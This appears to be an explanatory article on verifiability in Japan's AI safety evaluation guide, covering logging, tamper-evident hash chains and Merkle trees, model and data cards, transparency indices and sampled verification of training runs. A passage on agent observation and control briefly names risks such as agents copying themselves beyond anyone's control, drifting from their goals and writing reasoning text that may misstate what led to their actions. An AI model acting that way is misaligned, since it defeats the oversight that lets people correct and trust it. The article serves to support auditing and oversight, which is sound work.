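# Verifiability of AI systems in Japan's Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety

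## What Japan's guide means by verifiability

In Japanese guidance on artificial intelligence, verifiability means that people can check from records why an AI system behaved as it did and how its makers developed and supplied it. This matters most after something has gone wrong. For example, a company can find out why its system gave a harmful answer only if somebody kept the evidence. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) covers verifiability in section 3.10 of its Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety (the Guide), as the tenth of the "perspectives" from which a company should examine its own system.

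The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a public body at the Innovation Platform Agency (IPA). It works with four research institutes, including RIKEN, under a partnership agreement, according to its slides (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The Guide is meant to offer basic concepts that developers and providers of AI systems can consult when they evaluate safety, according to its web page, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2024). Developers build and train the models, and providers put them into applications and services. Within those companies, J-AISI writes for the managers who run development or provision and the executives who are ultimately responsible for safety. The Guide is voluntary, with no penalty from J-AISI for ignoring it, and J-AISI states that it does not mean to restrict the development or spread of AI.

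The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has published three main versions of the Guide. The first, *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety (Version 1.00)*, came out on 18 September 2024, and a lightly revised Japanese text, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第1.01版）*, followed a week later. *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety (Version 1.10)*, published in March 2025, added questions for systems that handle images as well as text. The current version, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第1.20版）*, dates from 7 July 2026 and extends the Guide to AI agent systems, in which a language model and its surrounding software plan and carry out actions by themselves. In August 2026, J-AISI still offered this version only in Japanese.

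### The text of section 3.10

In Section 3.10, which is less than a page long, J-AISI sets the goal that various kinds of checking should be possible from the training of the model, through development and provision, to the time of use. This includes checking the course of events behind the system's behaviour and how the companies involved carried out development and provision. J-AISI also makes the broad claim that being able to check these things makes it possible to evaluate a system from the guide's other perspectives.

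J-AISI groups its perspectives under six "key elements" of AI safety: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It places verifiability only under transparency, reasoning that it helps end users understand how the system behaves. This reason is slightly odd, since few end users will read server logs. The connection is clearer in the definition of transparency, which J-AISI takes from the government's AI Guidelines for Business. Transparency there means giving stakeholders reasonable information, as far as necessary and technically possible, while keeping the system verifiable. A company can hardly give stakeholders reliable information about behaviour it cannot check.

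J-AISI warns that when a safety problem occurs in a poorly verifiable system, the company may be unable to find the cause and therefore unable to take measures against a recurrence. The benefit of verifiability described in section 3.10 thus comes after an incident. Elsewhere in version 1.20, J-AISI distinguishes measures against recurrence from preventive measures, which limit in advance what an agent can do.

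Then come the example evaluation items. The main one is whether logs, technical specifications and similar material allow someone to check the outline, origins and operation of the system, model and data, and whether the design permits evaluation from the perspectives in sections 3.1 to 3.9. Two concrete questions go with it:

- Has the company created system cards, model cards and data cards (structured documents that describe a whole system, a model or a dataset)?
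- When evaluators enter various test data, does the system properly record data logs?

Both questions are about whether something exists, so a company whose model card is full of errors could truthfully answer yes to the first. The second includes the word "properly", but J-AISI does not define it. Section 3.10 does not list which events to record, set a retention period or mention protecting entries from later changes. The second question also concerns test data, although the goal a few lines earlier covers the time of use. A system that logs everything during testing but nothing once customers are using it would therefore satisfy the item without meeting the goal.

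The Japanese wording has barely changed since 2024. J-AISI carried it over into version 1.10, and version 1.20 has the same sentences. The English translations of versions 1.00 and 1.10 also match each other, but they are weaker than the Japanese in two places. The goal in Japanese is to be able to check the *keii* (経緯) behind the system's behavior, meaning the circumstances that led up to it. The English has only "how the system is operating". An engineer could see how a chatbot is operating from a dashboard showing that it is online and answers within two seconds, but could not learn from that dashboard why the chatbot misinformed a customer last Tuesday.

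The English translation also weakens the claim about the remaining perspectives. In the Japanese, evaluation from those perspectives "becomes possible", whereas in the English, verifiability "will attribute to" such evaluations, presumably a slip for "contribute". The translation is stronger on one point, where it tells readers that they "should ensure" what the Japanese only describes as a state to aim for. J-AISI asks readers of the English to refer to the original for accuracy, so the Japanese wording takes precedence.

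The verifiability section stayed the same in 2026, which is a little surprising. To prepare version 1.20, J-AISI drew more than 200 descriptions of risk from 34 documents on agents. It then added questions about agents to several of the older perspectives and created a new one, observation and control, in section 3.11. According to the accompanying slides, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026), it added nothing to verifiability because neither the literature survey nor a follow-up survey had found any agent-related risk under that heading.

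This result may partly reflect how J-AISI sorted the risks. An appendix to version 1.20 describes the danger that an agent's decision-making becomes a black box, so that nobody can understand its grounds or its *keii*. The same word appears in section 3.10, but J-AISI placed the risk under explainability. The cross-reference in section 3.10 also still stops at section 3.9, so it doesn't cover the new perspective on agents in section 3.11, although much of that section concerns records of what an agent did.

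### Where the term comes from

The term "verifiability" appeared before the Guide, in draft guidelines for AI research and development that Japan's communications ministry published in July 2017. Under their principle of transparency, developers were to pay attention to the verifiability of a system's inputs and outputs and the explainability of its judgements. In *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, economy ministry official 飯野 (2024) lists the 2017 document first among the national guidelines that led to the AI Guidelines for Business, which the two ministries issued in April 2024 and J-AISI used as a basis for the Guide. Section 3.10 of the Guide extends verifiability beyond inputs and outputs to the whole process of building and supplying a system.

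The AI Guidelines for Business place verifiability under transparency, together with advice on keeping logs. They place traceability, the ability to follow data and decisions forward and backward through development, provision and use, under a separate principle of accountability. J-AISI did not make accountability a key element of the Guide, reasoning that companies secure it by confirming their measures on the six key elements, dividing up responsibility and disclosing information where necessary. As a result, traceability has no perspective of its own in the Guide. The Guide covers parts of it in section 3.9, in the item on managing the provenance of data, and in section 3.10, in the question about the origins of the system, model and data (the English version has "lineage").

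### One wrong answer, four concepts

Verifiability, explainability, transparency and traceability overlap, so they are easiest to tell apart with a made-up case. Suppose a customer asks a travel insurer's chatbot whether the policy covers a trip cancelled because of illness. The chatbot replies that it does and that no doctor's certificate is needed. The customer cancels and files a claim, but the insurer refuses it because the current policy requires a certificate.

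Explainability would have helped the customer when the chatbot answered. In section 3.7, J-AISI describes it as a state in which people can confirm the grounds for an output, within technically reasonable limits, so that end users can judge how much to rely on it. If the chatbot had shown the clause behind its reply, an attentive customer might have noticed that the clause came from last year's policy.

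Verifiability helps the insurer three months later, when the complaint reaches its engineers. They can retrieve the conversation, the model version and instructions used that day, and the document that a search step gave the model before it answered. They can also look up how the team tested the chatbot before launch. They might find that the search step returned an expired policy and that nobody had tested for this.

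Traceability lets the insurer find out who loaded the file containing the expired policy and who approved it. The insurer can also identify the other customers who received answers that drew on that file.

Transparency requires the insurer to tell customers, before the mistake, that they are talking to an AI system and what its limits are. After the mistake, the insurer must give the customer a reasonable account of what happened. The Japanese definition also requires the insurer to keep the system verifiable, so that others could check the basis for that account.

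An insurer can have one of these without another. If its chatbot displays sources but the company deletes every conversation at midnight, the system is explainable but barely verifiable. Conversely, if the search step had supplied the right clause and the model had misread it, good logs would record exactly what went in and came out, but the engineers might still not know why the model misread it. How much of the *keii* a company can recover therefore depends on where the fault lay, because ordinary records cover events around the model much better than events inside it.

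### Verifiability and verification

In section 5.1.4 of version 1.20, on the technical evaluation of agents, J-AISI introduces two similar-looking terms, verification and validation. Verification confirms that a design and its specifications meet the requirements, while validation confirms that the system works as intended in a real environment. To verify an agent, evaluators go through checklists against architecture documents and permission settings. To validate it, they run the system with test data in realistic conditions, record and inspect the logs, stage attacks and test the mechanisms by which a human can stop the agent. For the insurer, verification would establish that the specification limits the search step to current policies, and validation would establish that the search step ignores the old ones when it runs.

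The Japanese word for verification here, *kenshō* (検証), is also the first half of the word for verifiability, but in section 3.10 it has its ordinary, broader meaning of checking. The section therefore covers more than the paperwork side of evaluation. Of its two concrete questions, only the one about cards fits the narrower sense of verification. The one about logs belongs with validation, where J-AISI itself puts the recording and checking of logs. The English text of version 1.10 does not reliably show the difference, because in section 4.2 J-AISI translates *kenshō* of a whole system as "validation" in one paragraph and as "verification" in the next.

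### Which evaluations need records

J-AISI's own example items provide a way to test the claim that verifiability makes the other evaluations possible. For each of the nine perspectives in sections 3.1 to 3.9, the table separates what an evaluator could settle using only a chat window from what requires records or inside access. The table omits the agent items. The sorting is a judgement, and others might classify borderline items differently.

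| Perspective | Testable from inputs and outputs | Needs records or inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | Requests for dangerous information; toxicity scores | Nothing essential |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Answers to factual questions | Documents retrieved by a search step, unless the system displays them |
| Fairness and inclusion | The same question with a person's attributes changed; readability scores | Nothing essential |
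| High-risk and unintended use | Requests outside the expected uses | A statement of what the expected uses are |
| Privacy | Attempts to extract personal data | The training data, to confirm that an extracted detail is genuine |
| Security | Malicious instructions; costly repeated inputs | Access settings of connected databases |
| Explainability | Whether the system displays sources or reasoning steps | Nothing essential, as J-AISI words the items |
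| Robustness | Repeated, reworded or garbled inputs | Nothing essential |
| Data quality | Very little | The data, their provenance and their configuration management |

Four of the nine perspectives need no records from the company, and four more need them only in part. Data quality is the only one an evaluator could hardly begin to assess without them. The Japanese sentence is therefore too strong if read literally, and the English translation is more accurate once "attribute" is corrected to "contribute".

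On a more generous reading, the claim holds up fairly well, because J-AISI means more by evaluation than a single round of tests. It describes evaluation as a comprehensive management process that shows how safe a system is and helps keep it safe, and it expects companies to repeat it during development, provision and use. A toxicity score from March is of little use in September if nobody recorded which model, settings and test questions produced it. Some of the Guide's methods also start from records, such as inspecting configuration screens and logs or reviewing a company's safety documents.

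In the insurer's case, an outside tester could have caught the false answer with one well-chosen question. But questions alone could not have led the tester to the expired file with any certainty, and the chatbot will keep giving the same advice until somebody removes that file. This fits the risk J-AISI names in section 3.10, which is about finding the causes of failures, a separate and often harder task than detecting them.

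### How much a company can take from the section

Taguchi and Itoh (2025) criticise the Guide as too abstract to derive test items from. This criticism fits the verifiability perspective better than the robustness one. For robustness, J-AISI asks whether a system responds consistently when it receives the same data several times. An engineer would have to choose a threshold for "consistently", but could write the test in an afternoon. For verifiability, the engineer must first decide what a card should contain, which events belong in a log and what counts as recording them properly. These decisions make up most of the work, and Section 3.10 doesn't help with any of them.

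The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) describes the Guide as a set of basic concepts, introduces every list of items as examples, and states that the Guide's perspectives are not exhaustive and will probably change. Section 3.10, which points companies towards cards and logs, is adequate for a guide of that kind. But in a report on fiscal 2025, J-AISI wrote that it does not want AI safety to remain an abstract philosophy and that it emphasizes methods people can apply in practice. Section 3.10 does not meet that standard yet, because even after two revisions of the Guide, a company cannot tell from it whether its logs would be good enough.

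## Logs of what an AI system did

One of the questions in section 3.10 of the Guide is whether a system records its logs "properly". The travel insurer's chatbot can illustrate what that would take. Suppose that in June, a mediator with no connection to the insurer has to establish why the chatbot told a customer in March that a claim for illness needed no doctor's certificate. The engineers' memories have faded, and the mediator has no particular reason to trust them anyway. The mediator therefore has to rely largely on the log, the time-ordered record of events that the software wrote automatically while the chatbot ran.

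### What a log has to contain

| Item | The insurer's entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date, time and time zone of each step | Nobody can match the conversation to the policy then in force |
| Model and configuration version | The model release, instructions and settings in use | Engineers test a newer chatbot, which answers correctly |
| Input | The question and the conversation before it | Nobody knows whether the customer mentioned illness |
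| Retrieved data | The clause that the search step returned, and its file version | An expired policy looks the same as a misreading of the current one |
| Tool calls with parameters | A contract lookup, with the number sent and the result | A faulty lookup looks like a faulty model |
| Output | The full answer | The customer's screenshot is the only evidence |
| Human approvals | Who approved the policy file and the release, and on what conditions | Nobody can say who accepted the risk |

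A log needs to include the output because language models usually pick each word partly at random, so putting the same question to the same model again may produce a different answer. It also needs to include the retrieved text, not just the file name. If somebody replaces the expired policy in April under the same name, the log will point the mediator to a document that the chatbot never received.

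*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a common format for log entries. Each entry records the time, the event type, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment (the particular installation that customers use). A reviewer can then list in order everything that happened to one deployment in a given month. The same log records human decisions as well as technical events, so an approval entry includes who gave the approval, the reason, what it covers and any conditions. In many companies these details are scattered across emails, configuration files and separate tracking tools, and investigators have to piece them together afterwards.

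Japan's official advice is much less specific. *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, says companies should keep logs of training, of inference (the running of the finished model) and of the grounds for the system's decisions, as far as the amount and content of the data allow. It leaves companies to decide how often to record and how long to keep the logs, considering the technology, its purpose and how much the logs matter for finding the cause of an accident, working out how to prevent another, and proving who is liable for damage.

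These three purposes require different retention periods. To find the cause, the insurer needs its logs for as long as complaints take to arrive, which here is three months. To prevent another wrong answer, it also needs logs of similar conversations that nobody complained about. To prove liability, it may need the logs until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed, which can take years. The purposes also affect how often the insurer needs to record conversations. If it records one in ten, it will notice a common error soon enough, but there is a 90% chance that it has no record of the disputed conversation.

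### A tamper-evident log with four entries

The insurer runs the chatbot and keeps the log, so the mediator also has to consider whether an employee edited an entry after the complaint. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable, though it does not prevent them. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

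In a hash chain, each hash depends on the current entry, e(i), and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Take four entries:

- e(1): The customer asks whether the policy covers a trip cancelled because of illness.
- e(2): The search step returns a clause from last year's policy.
- e(3): The chatbot answers that the customer needs no certificate.
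- e(4): The customer ends the conversation.

An employee later changes e(2) so that it names the current policy, which makes it look as though the model misread a correct clause. Call the changed entry e′(2). The mediator recalculates the chain from the start and compares each result with the stored hash:

| Entry | Stored hash | Recalculated hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h(1) | H(h(0), e(1)) = h(1) | Matches |
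| 2 | h(2) | H(h(1), e′(2)) = h′(2) | Fails |
| 3 | h(3) | H(h′(2), e(3)) = h′(3) | Fails |
| 4 | h(4) | H(h′(3), e(4)) = h′(4) | Fails |

The hashes of entries 3 and 4 fail even though nobody changed those entries, because each hash depends on the one before it. The mediator can therefore look at the earliest entry whose hash fails.

A careful employee can get round this by replacing the last three stored hashes with the recalculated ones, since anyone can calculate H. The chain is then consistent, and a mediator who has only the insurer's copy will find nothing wrong. Deleting e(4) is even easier, because the remaining three entries still form a valid chain.

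The insurer can make such rewriting detectable by depositing the latest hash, h(4), with an outsider, such as a timestamping service, before any dispute arises. The employee can still rebuild the insurer's chain, but the rebuilt chain will end in h′(4), which won't match the outsider's h(4). One deposited hash is enough to reveal a change to any entry written before the deposit. Entries written since the last deposit can still be rewritten undetected, so an insurer that deposits a hash every midnight leaves up to a day of entries unprotected.

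Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. This is slightly overstated, because it holds only if the auditors got the latest hash from a source other than the log. The paper mentions outside timestamping as a way to strengthen a log, but the checking function in its sample software takes only the log file, so it would accept a chain that somebody had rebuilt in full.

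### Proving one entry among a million

The mediator can check a single entry in a chain, such as e(2), against the lodged hash only if the insurer also supplies every later entry, and these might include a million entries from other customers' conversations. A Merkle tree avoids this. The insurer hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The insurer then lodges the root with the outsider.

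For the four entries above, let a(i) be the hash of e(i). The root is H(H(a(1), a(2)), H(a(3), a(4))). To prove that e(2) belongs to the log, the insurer gives the mediator e(2) and two hashes, a(1) and H(a(3), a(4)). The mediator hashes e(2) to get a(2), computes H(a(1), a(2)), hashes that together with H(a(3), a(4)), and compares the result with the lodged root. The mediator never sees the other customers' conversations. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 2^20 (1,048,576) entries needs 20 hashes.

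Neither a chain nor a tree can show that every event was logged. If the software had never written e(2), the chain from the question to the answer would still be unbroken. Hashes also cannot show that an entry is true. If the software records the wrong model version, the false entry will still pass the hash check. The mediator may still find such gaps and errors by comparing the log with records outside the insurer's control, such as the customer's screenshot or the logs of another company whose service the chatbot called.

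### What a durable record costs

A log entry can also go missing by accident. Software may send its reply immediately and write the record to disk a moment later. If the machine crashes in between, the insurer has no record of the reply the customer received.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that checks each request to an AI system against a fixed rule, records the decision and returns a digitally signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the record has reached durable storage, and a client who keeps it can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record. The prototype also gathers records into batches, builds a Merkle tree over each batch, and signs the root together with a hash that links it to the previous batch.

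Beshane measured the prototype on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four worker threads:

| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check only, no record | 0.0009 ms | about 1,718,000 |
| Signed record that a crash might erase | 0.14 ms | about 27,200 |
| Signed record, after waiting for durable storage | 16 ms | about 240 |

Adding threads did not increase the durable rate, because records had to enter the log one at a time. Building and signing a batch of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking that one record belonged to the batch took about 4 microseconds.

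This slowdown is small for a chatbot. A customer who waits two seconds for an answer will not notice another 16 milliseconds, and 240 requests a second comes to more than 20 million a day. Speed is therefore a weak reason for an insurer not to keep durable logs, though a provider with far more traffic would need a different design. The test used one machine, one simple rule, and no language model or network, so the figures cover only the recording step.

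Beshane acknowledges the remaining gaps. The prototype accepts whatever model name, user name and time the calling software supplies. An operator who controls the signing key could also show a customer and an auditor different histories, unless the two compare what they received or an outside witness holds the roots.

Ojewale and colleagues cover much more of a system's life, from choosing a model to handling incidents, but with less testing. Their open-source software attaches to common tools for training and running models. They call its overhead modest but report no measurements, and their examples, from a bank and a health system, are hypothetical. For a running chatbot, the software records hashes of each request and response, with an optional short preview. With hashes alone, the mediator could check an exact copy of the answer against the log but could not recover the answer from the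 log. The insurer would also need a fuller log, under stricter access controls.

### Agents and the July 2026 revision

Agents need more extensive logs than chatbots do, because they take actions as well as answer questions. Suppose the insurer replaces its chatbot with an agent that can look up contracts, pay small claims and pass tasks to other agents. A wrong payment might then result from a dozen steps, each of which looked reasonable given the step before.

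In the July 2026 revision, J-AISI dealt with such records outside verifiability, where its survey had found no risks specific to agents. It put the records into the new section 3.11, observation and control, where the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests that companies should be able to observe:

- the history of calls to components inside and outside the agent system, and of their execution
- the number of agents running, and what each has done
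- unauthorised changes to an agent's memory
- high-risk tasks, such as deleting files or raising access rights
- drift away from the original goal or the user's intention over a long run
- the computing resources used
- the reasoning text that the model writes as it works, known as its chain of thought

The number of agents matters because J-AISI's list of risks includes agents that copy themselves beyond anyone's control. A complete history of three agents would mislead the mediator if a fourth had also been running.

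That same month, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) issued the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research with a companion report on agents. More than 100 people contributed, including one from J-AISI. The companion report lists auditability as one of ten principles for agents. Auditability means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. The report recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected.

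The two documents differ mostly in how they classify logging. A company that worked through section 3.11 would collect much of what the Singapore document lists. J-AISI's survey result is also less surprising because J-AISI searched for descriptions of risks, and a missing log is more naturally described as a missing safeguard. Papers on agents warn of poisoned memory or stolen permissions, and they tend to list logging among the remedies.

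But some of the difference is substantive. In the Guide, observation means continuous monitoring to detect problems, and control means being able to stop or correct the agent when one appears. A company could achieve both with a live dashboard and histories that it deletes after a week. Section 3.11 doesn't cover how long to keep the histories, how to make them tamper-evident or whether an outsider could verify them. Bengio and colleagues include tamper evidence and reconstruction after an incident in the principle itself. They also make whoever operates the coordinating software responsible for keeping the trail coherent when agents from several organisations work together.

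The labels in version 1.20 widen the gap. J-AISI marks sections 3.1 to 3.7 as applying to both LLM systems (systems built on large language models) and agent systems, but marks section 3.10, on verifiability, as applying only to LLM systems. An agent developer who followed the labels would skip verifiability. J-AISI could fix most of this by adding a cross-reference between sections 3.10 and 3.11 and one item on keeping and protecting the histories.

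### Reasoning text and privacy

In the item on reasoning text, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) notes that some people argue against collecting or storing such text at all on safety grounds, but does not give their reasons. J-AISI suggests that companies that do store the text should consider measures such as encryption, and decrypt it to find the cause when an agent has departed from its goal or behaved improperly.

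Encryption makes sense, because reasoning text can repeat anything the agent has read. Bengio and colleagues, citing Google's approach to agent security, point out that logs containing user inputs and tool parameters become targets for attack. But observation is meant to reveal problems, and a company can't use the text for that if it decrypts it only after noticing a problem. It would have to check the text automatically before encrypting it. Reasoning text is also model output and may not accurately describe what led to an action, so investigators should compare it with the recorded tool calls.

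Ordinary logs can also conflict with privacy. The insurance customer may have named an illness in the question, which the insurer needs to keep in order to explain the answer. But logs also help protect privacy, because without them nobody could find out who had misused the data. J-AISI asks, under privacy, whether a company can detect and log an agent's access to personal information.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend favoring metadata over raw text in logs, with systematic redaction. In the insurer's case, metadata would show that a conversation took place at 14:02 but not what the chatbot told the customer.

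Hash chains also make deletion difficult, because removing a customer's words from an entry looks the same as tampering. To avoid this, the insurer can keep the words in a separate encrypted store and put only the hash of the encrypted text in the chain. When the retention period ends, the insurer destroys the key, which makes the text unreadable and leaves the chain intact. Hashing the unencrypted words would protect them less because, as Beshane notes, a hash does not keep a field confidential if the field has few possible values. For example, a computer can quickly hash all of the roughly 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century.

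### Article 12 and the logging standards

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which Bengio and colleagues quote, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify emerging risks, monitor systems once they are on the market and oversee their operation. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, but a chatbot that only explains travel insurance would probably not count as high-risk.

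Article 12 is stronger than section 3.10 of the Guide in that it is binding and covers the system's whole lifetime, whereas J-AISI's question about logs concerns test data. Article 12's purposes for logging also relate more to continuing supervision, while those of the Japanese ministries centre on accidents and their consequences.

Whether logs must be tamper-evident is less settled. Bengio and colleagues describe tamper-evident logs as part of a baseline on which regulators and standards bodies are converging, but the text they quote from Article 12 requires only automatic recording. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) translate the Act into practical checks in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. Their checks include tamper-evident logs, but they take that check from an auditing manual and list it under human oversight.

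A company that builds on somebody else's model can log the model name that the supplier reports, but the log will not show a change if the supplier alters the model and keeps the name. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, explain that the company selling the finished recruitment system is responsible for compliance, yet depends on the model's supplier for technical information.

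Under the Act's 2024 text, Article 12 applies to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for most of them, so the binding date depends on the Act's current wording.

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. Once the EU recognises a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use with a risk management system. Its European counterpart is prEN 18229-1.

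Neither standard was final in June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that month that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment on a draft. DIN, the German standards body, labels the international text "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the German version as a final draft. iTeh Standards lists 14 June 2027 as the forecast publication date for the European edition on its page *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. A company that wanted a finished European logging standard in December 2026 was therefore probably still working from drafts.

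## Documents on how an AI system was built

Logs start when the software starts running, so the mediator in the insurance case cannot learn from them which data the supplier used to train the chatbot's model or what the insurer tested before launch. The mediator needs documents written by people for that, and people can leave things out or get them wrong.

### System, model and data cards

In section 3.10 of the Guide, J-AISI names model cards, data cards and system cards but does not prescribe their contents, so companies mostly follow practice that began elsewhere. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, describes them as structured summaries of a model's characteristics and intended uses. Google researchers introduced data cards in 2022, building on the "datasheets for datasets" proposed by Gebru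 and colleagues in 2018. Meta used the name "system card" in 2022 for descriptions of whole systems, and OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023.

| Card | Typical contents | What the mediator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data card | Sources, collection, labelling, cleaning, known gaps | Whether the files behind the search step were meant to include only current policies |
| Model card | Version, intended uses, test results, known weaknesses | Whether the supplier advised against using the model to explain contracts |
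| System card | The model together with its instructions, search step, safeguards and tests | Whether the insurer tested the chatbot on clauses that had changed since last year |

Companies use the term "system card" loosely. The system cards that large developers publish with new models mostly report tests of the model, so an insurer that builds on such a model still has to describe its own system.

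### Data provenance and component lists

A data card describes a dataset at one moment, but data provenance, the record of where data came from and how people changed it, has to be updated whenever the data change. In section 3.9, the Japan AI Safety Institute asks whether a company can manage provenance properly, for example with software tools. The question covers training data, test data and the documents a search step draws on, so it applies to the insurer even if it has never trained a model. A provenance record for the policy files would give each file's source, policy year, loading date and later edits. Someone checking it could have found the expired policy before any customer did.

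In section 3.6 of version 1.20 of the Guide, J-AISI also asks whether a company can confirm that an agent's components are genuine by keeping a list of them and using signatures or authentication. The list can be a software bill of materials (SBOM), which covers the programs and libraries in a product, or an AI bill of materials (AI BOM), which adds items such as models and datasets.

To sign a model file, the supplier combines the file's hash with a secret key. The insurer then checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the insurer has the same file the supplier released. But the supplier may still have trained the model on data that the model card doesn't list.

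### Documentation duties and trade secrets

The AI Guidelines for Business, which are not binding either, are more specific about what to write down. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry ask developers to document their development process, their algorithms, and any data collection and labelling that affects the system's decisions. As far as possible, the documents should be in a form that third parties can use for validation. Companies should also keep their records available for a set period. They can use any suitable tool, provided people can easily check the records later.

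The ministries add that developers need not disclose all of these documents. A company need not give its stakeholders algorithms or source code, and it may protect privacy and trade secrets, but the demands on explainability and accountability still apply. The insurer's supplier could therefore refuse to publish a list of its training data, but it should still have a list that an outsider could validate, so some outsiders would have to see more than the public does.

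### How much developers disclose

The best-known measure of such disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers companies that build large general-purpose models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 34 of which concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model. Each indicator comes with notes on what counts as sufficient disclosure. The researchers asked companies for reports on their practices, and for the six companies they scored without a report, they gathered public information themselves. AI agents helped with the search, and people reviewed everything the agents found.

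The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), and how people use the models and what effects this has. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers changed many indicators, made several harder to meet, and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's web page. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

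The index also measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure was true. IBM scored 95 because it answered nearly every question, and a company could earn the same score with false answers.

Research from 2026 mostly compares documents with other documents. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of the index's indicators to 41 releases from 17 model families to track what developers disclose about the main phase of training from one release to the next. *ES-Trace* (2026) follows the references in the documentation of code-writing models and checks which model each referenced document describes. This check is useful because a card can cite an accurate paper about an earlier model. Neither study compares a card with the training itself, which would require access to the developer's files.

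### Rerunning samples of the training

If the insurer's supplier writes in a data card that it used only licensed text, a checker could repeat the whole training and see whether it produces the same model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The paper suggests rerunning only a small part of the training and checking the rest with tests that need less computing power.

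Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a recent version of this method:

1. The developer publishes a plan that specifies the dataset, the model's design and the training settings.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Each segment of 50 training steps has a checkpoint at its start and its end, and a list of the data used in between.
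3. The developer hashes the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and lodges the root on a ledger, so that later changes would show.
4. A random draw, which nobody could have predicted before the root was on the ledger, picks some of the segments.
5. The checker confirms that the checkpoints for those segments match the root, reruns the 50 steps on the planned data, and compares the result with the developer's end checkpoint.

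Let w be the weights at the start of a segment, w′ the end weights that the developer lodged, and ŵ the end weights from the rerun. The error is the distance between the two end points, divided by how far the rerun moved the weights:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

A segment trained as reported gives an error close to 0. If the developer skipped the training and submitted the same checkpoint as both start and end, the error is exactly 1. The checker accepts the run if every segment's error is below a chosen tolerance.

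If the developer invented a share s of the segments and the checker draws k of them, the chance of drawing only genuine segments is at most (1 − s)^k. With ten draws, a run that is half invented passes about 0.1% of the time, and one that is one-tenth invented up to 35%. In the experiments, 31% to 49% of the one-tenth-invented runs passed, depending on the type of network. The checker would need 29 draws to catch 95% of runs that are one-tenth invented.

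Rerunning the samples is quick. One network took 24.8 seconds to train, and rerunning ten segments of its training took 0.38 seconds. But the full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the checker also carries out a complete training run to learn what honest training looks like. Choi and colleagues say their own methods need extra compute equal to as little as 1.3% of that used in the original training.

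The method depends on several assumptions:

- The developer must not know the draws before lodging the whole run, or it could cheat in the segments that nobody will check.
- The segments must form one continuous run that ends in the released model. Otherwise the developer could lodge an honest run and release a different model. Nguyen and colleagues leave this check to future work.
- The checker must receive weights and training data, and keep them secret. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) eases this problem by hashing the training data into a tree as well, so that the developer reveals only the data for the sampled steps.

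The evidence is also still small in scale, since Nguyen and colleagues tested networks of at most 500,000 weights, far fewer than a leading language model has. They did not build the ledger or test against forgers who design false checkpoints to survive a rerun.

### Why honest reruns differ

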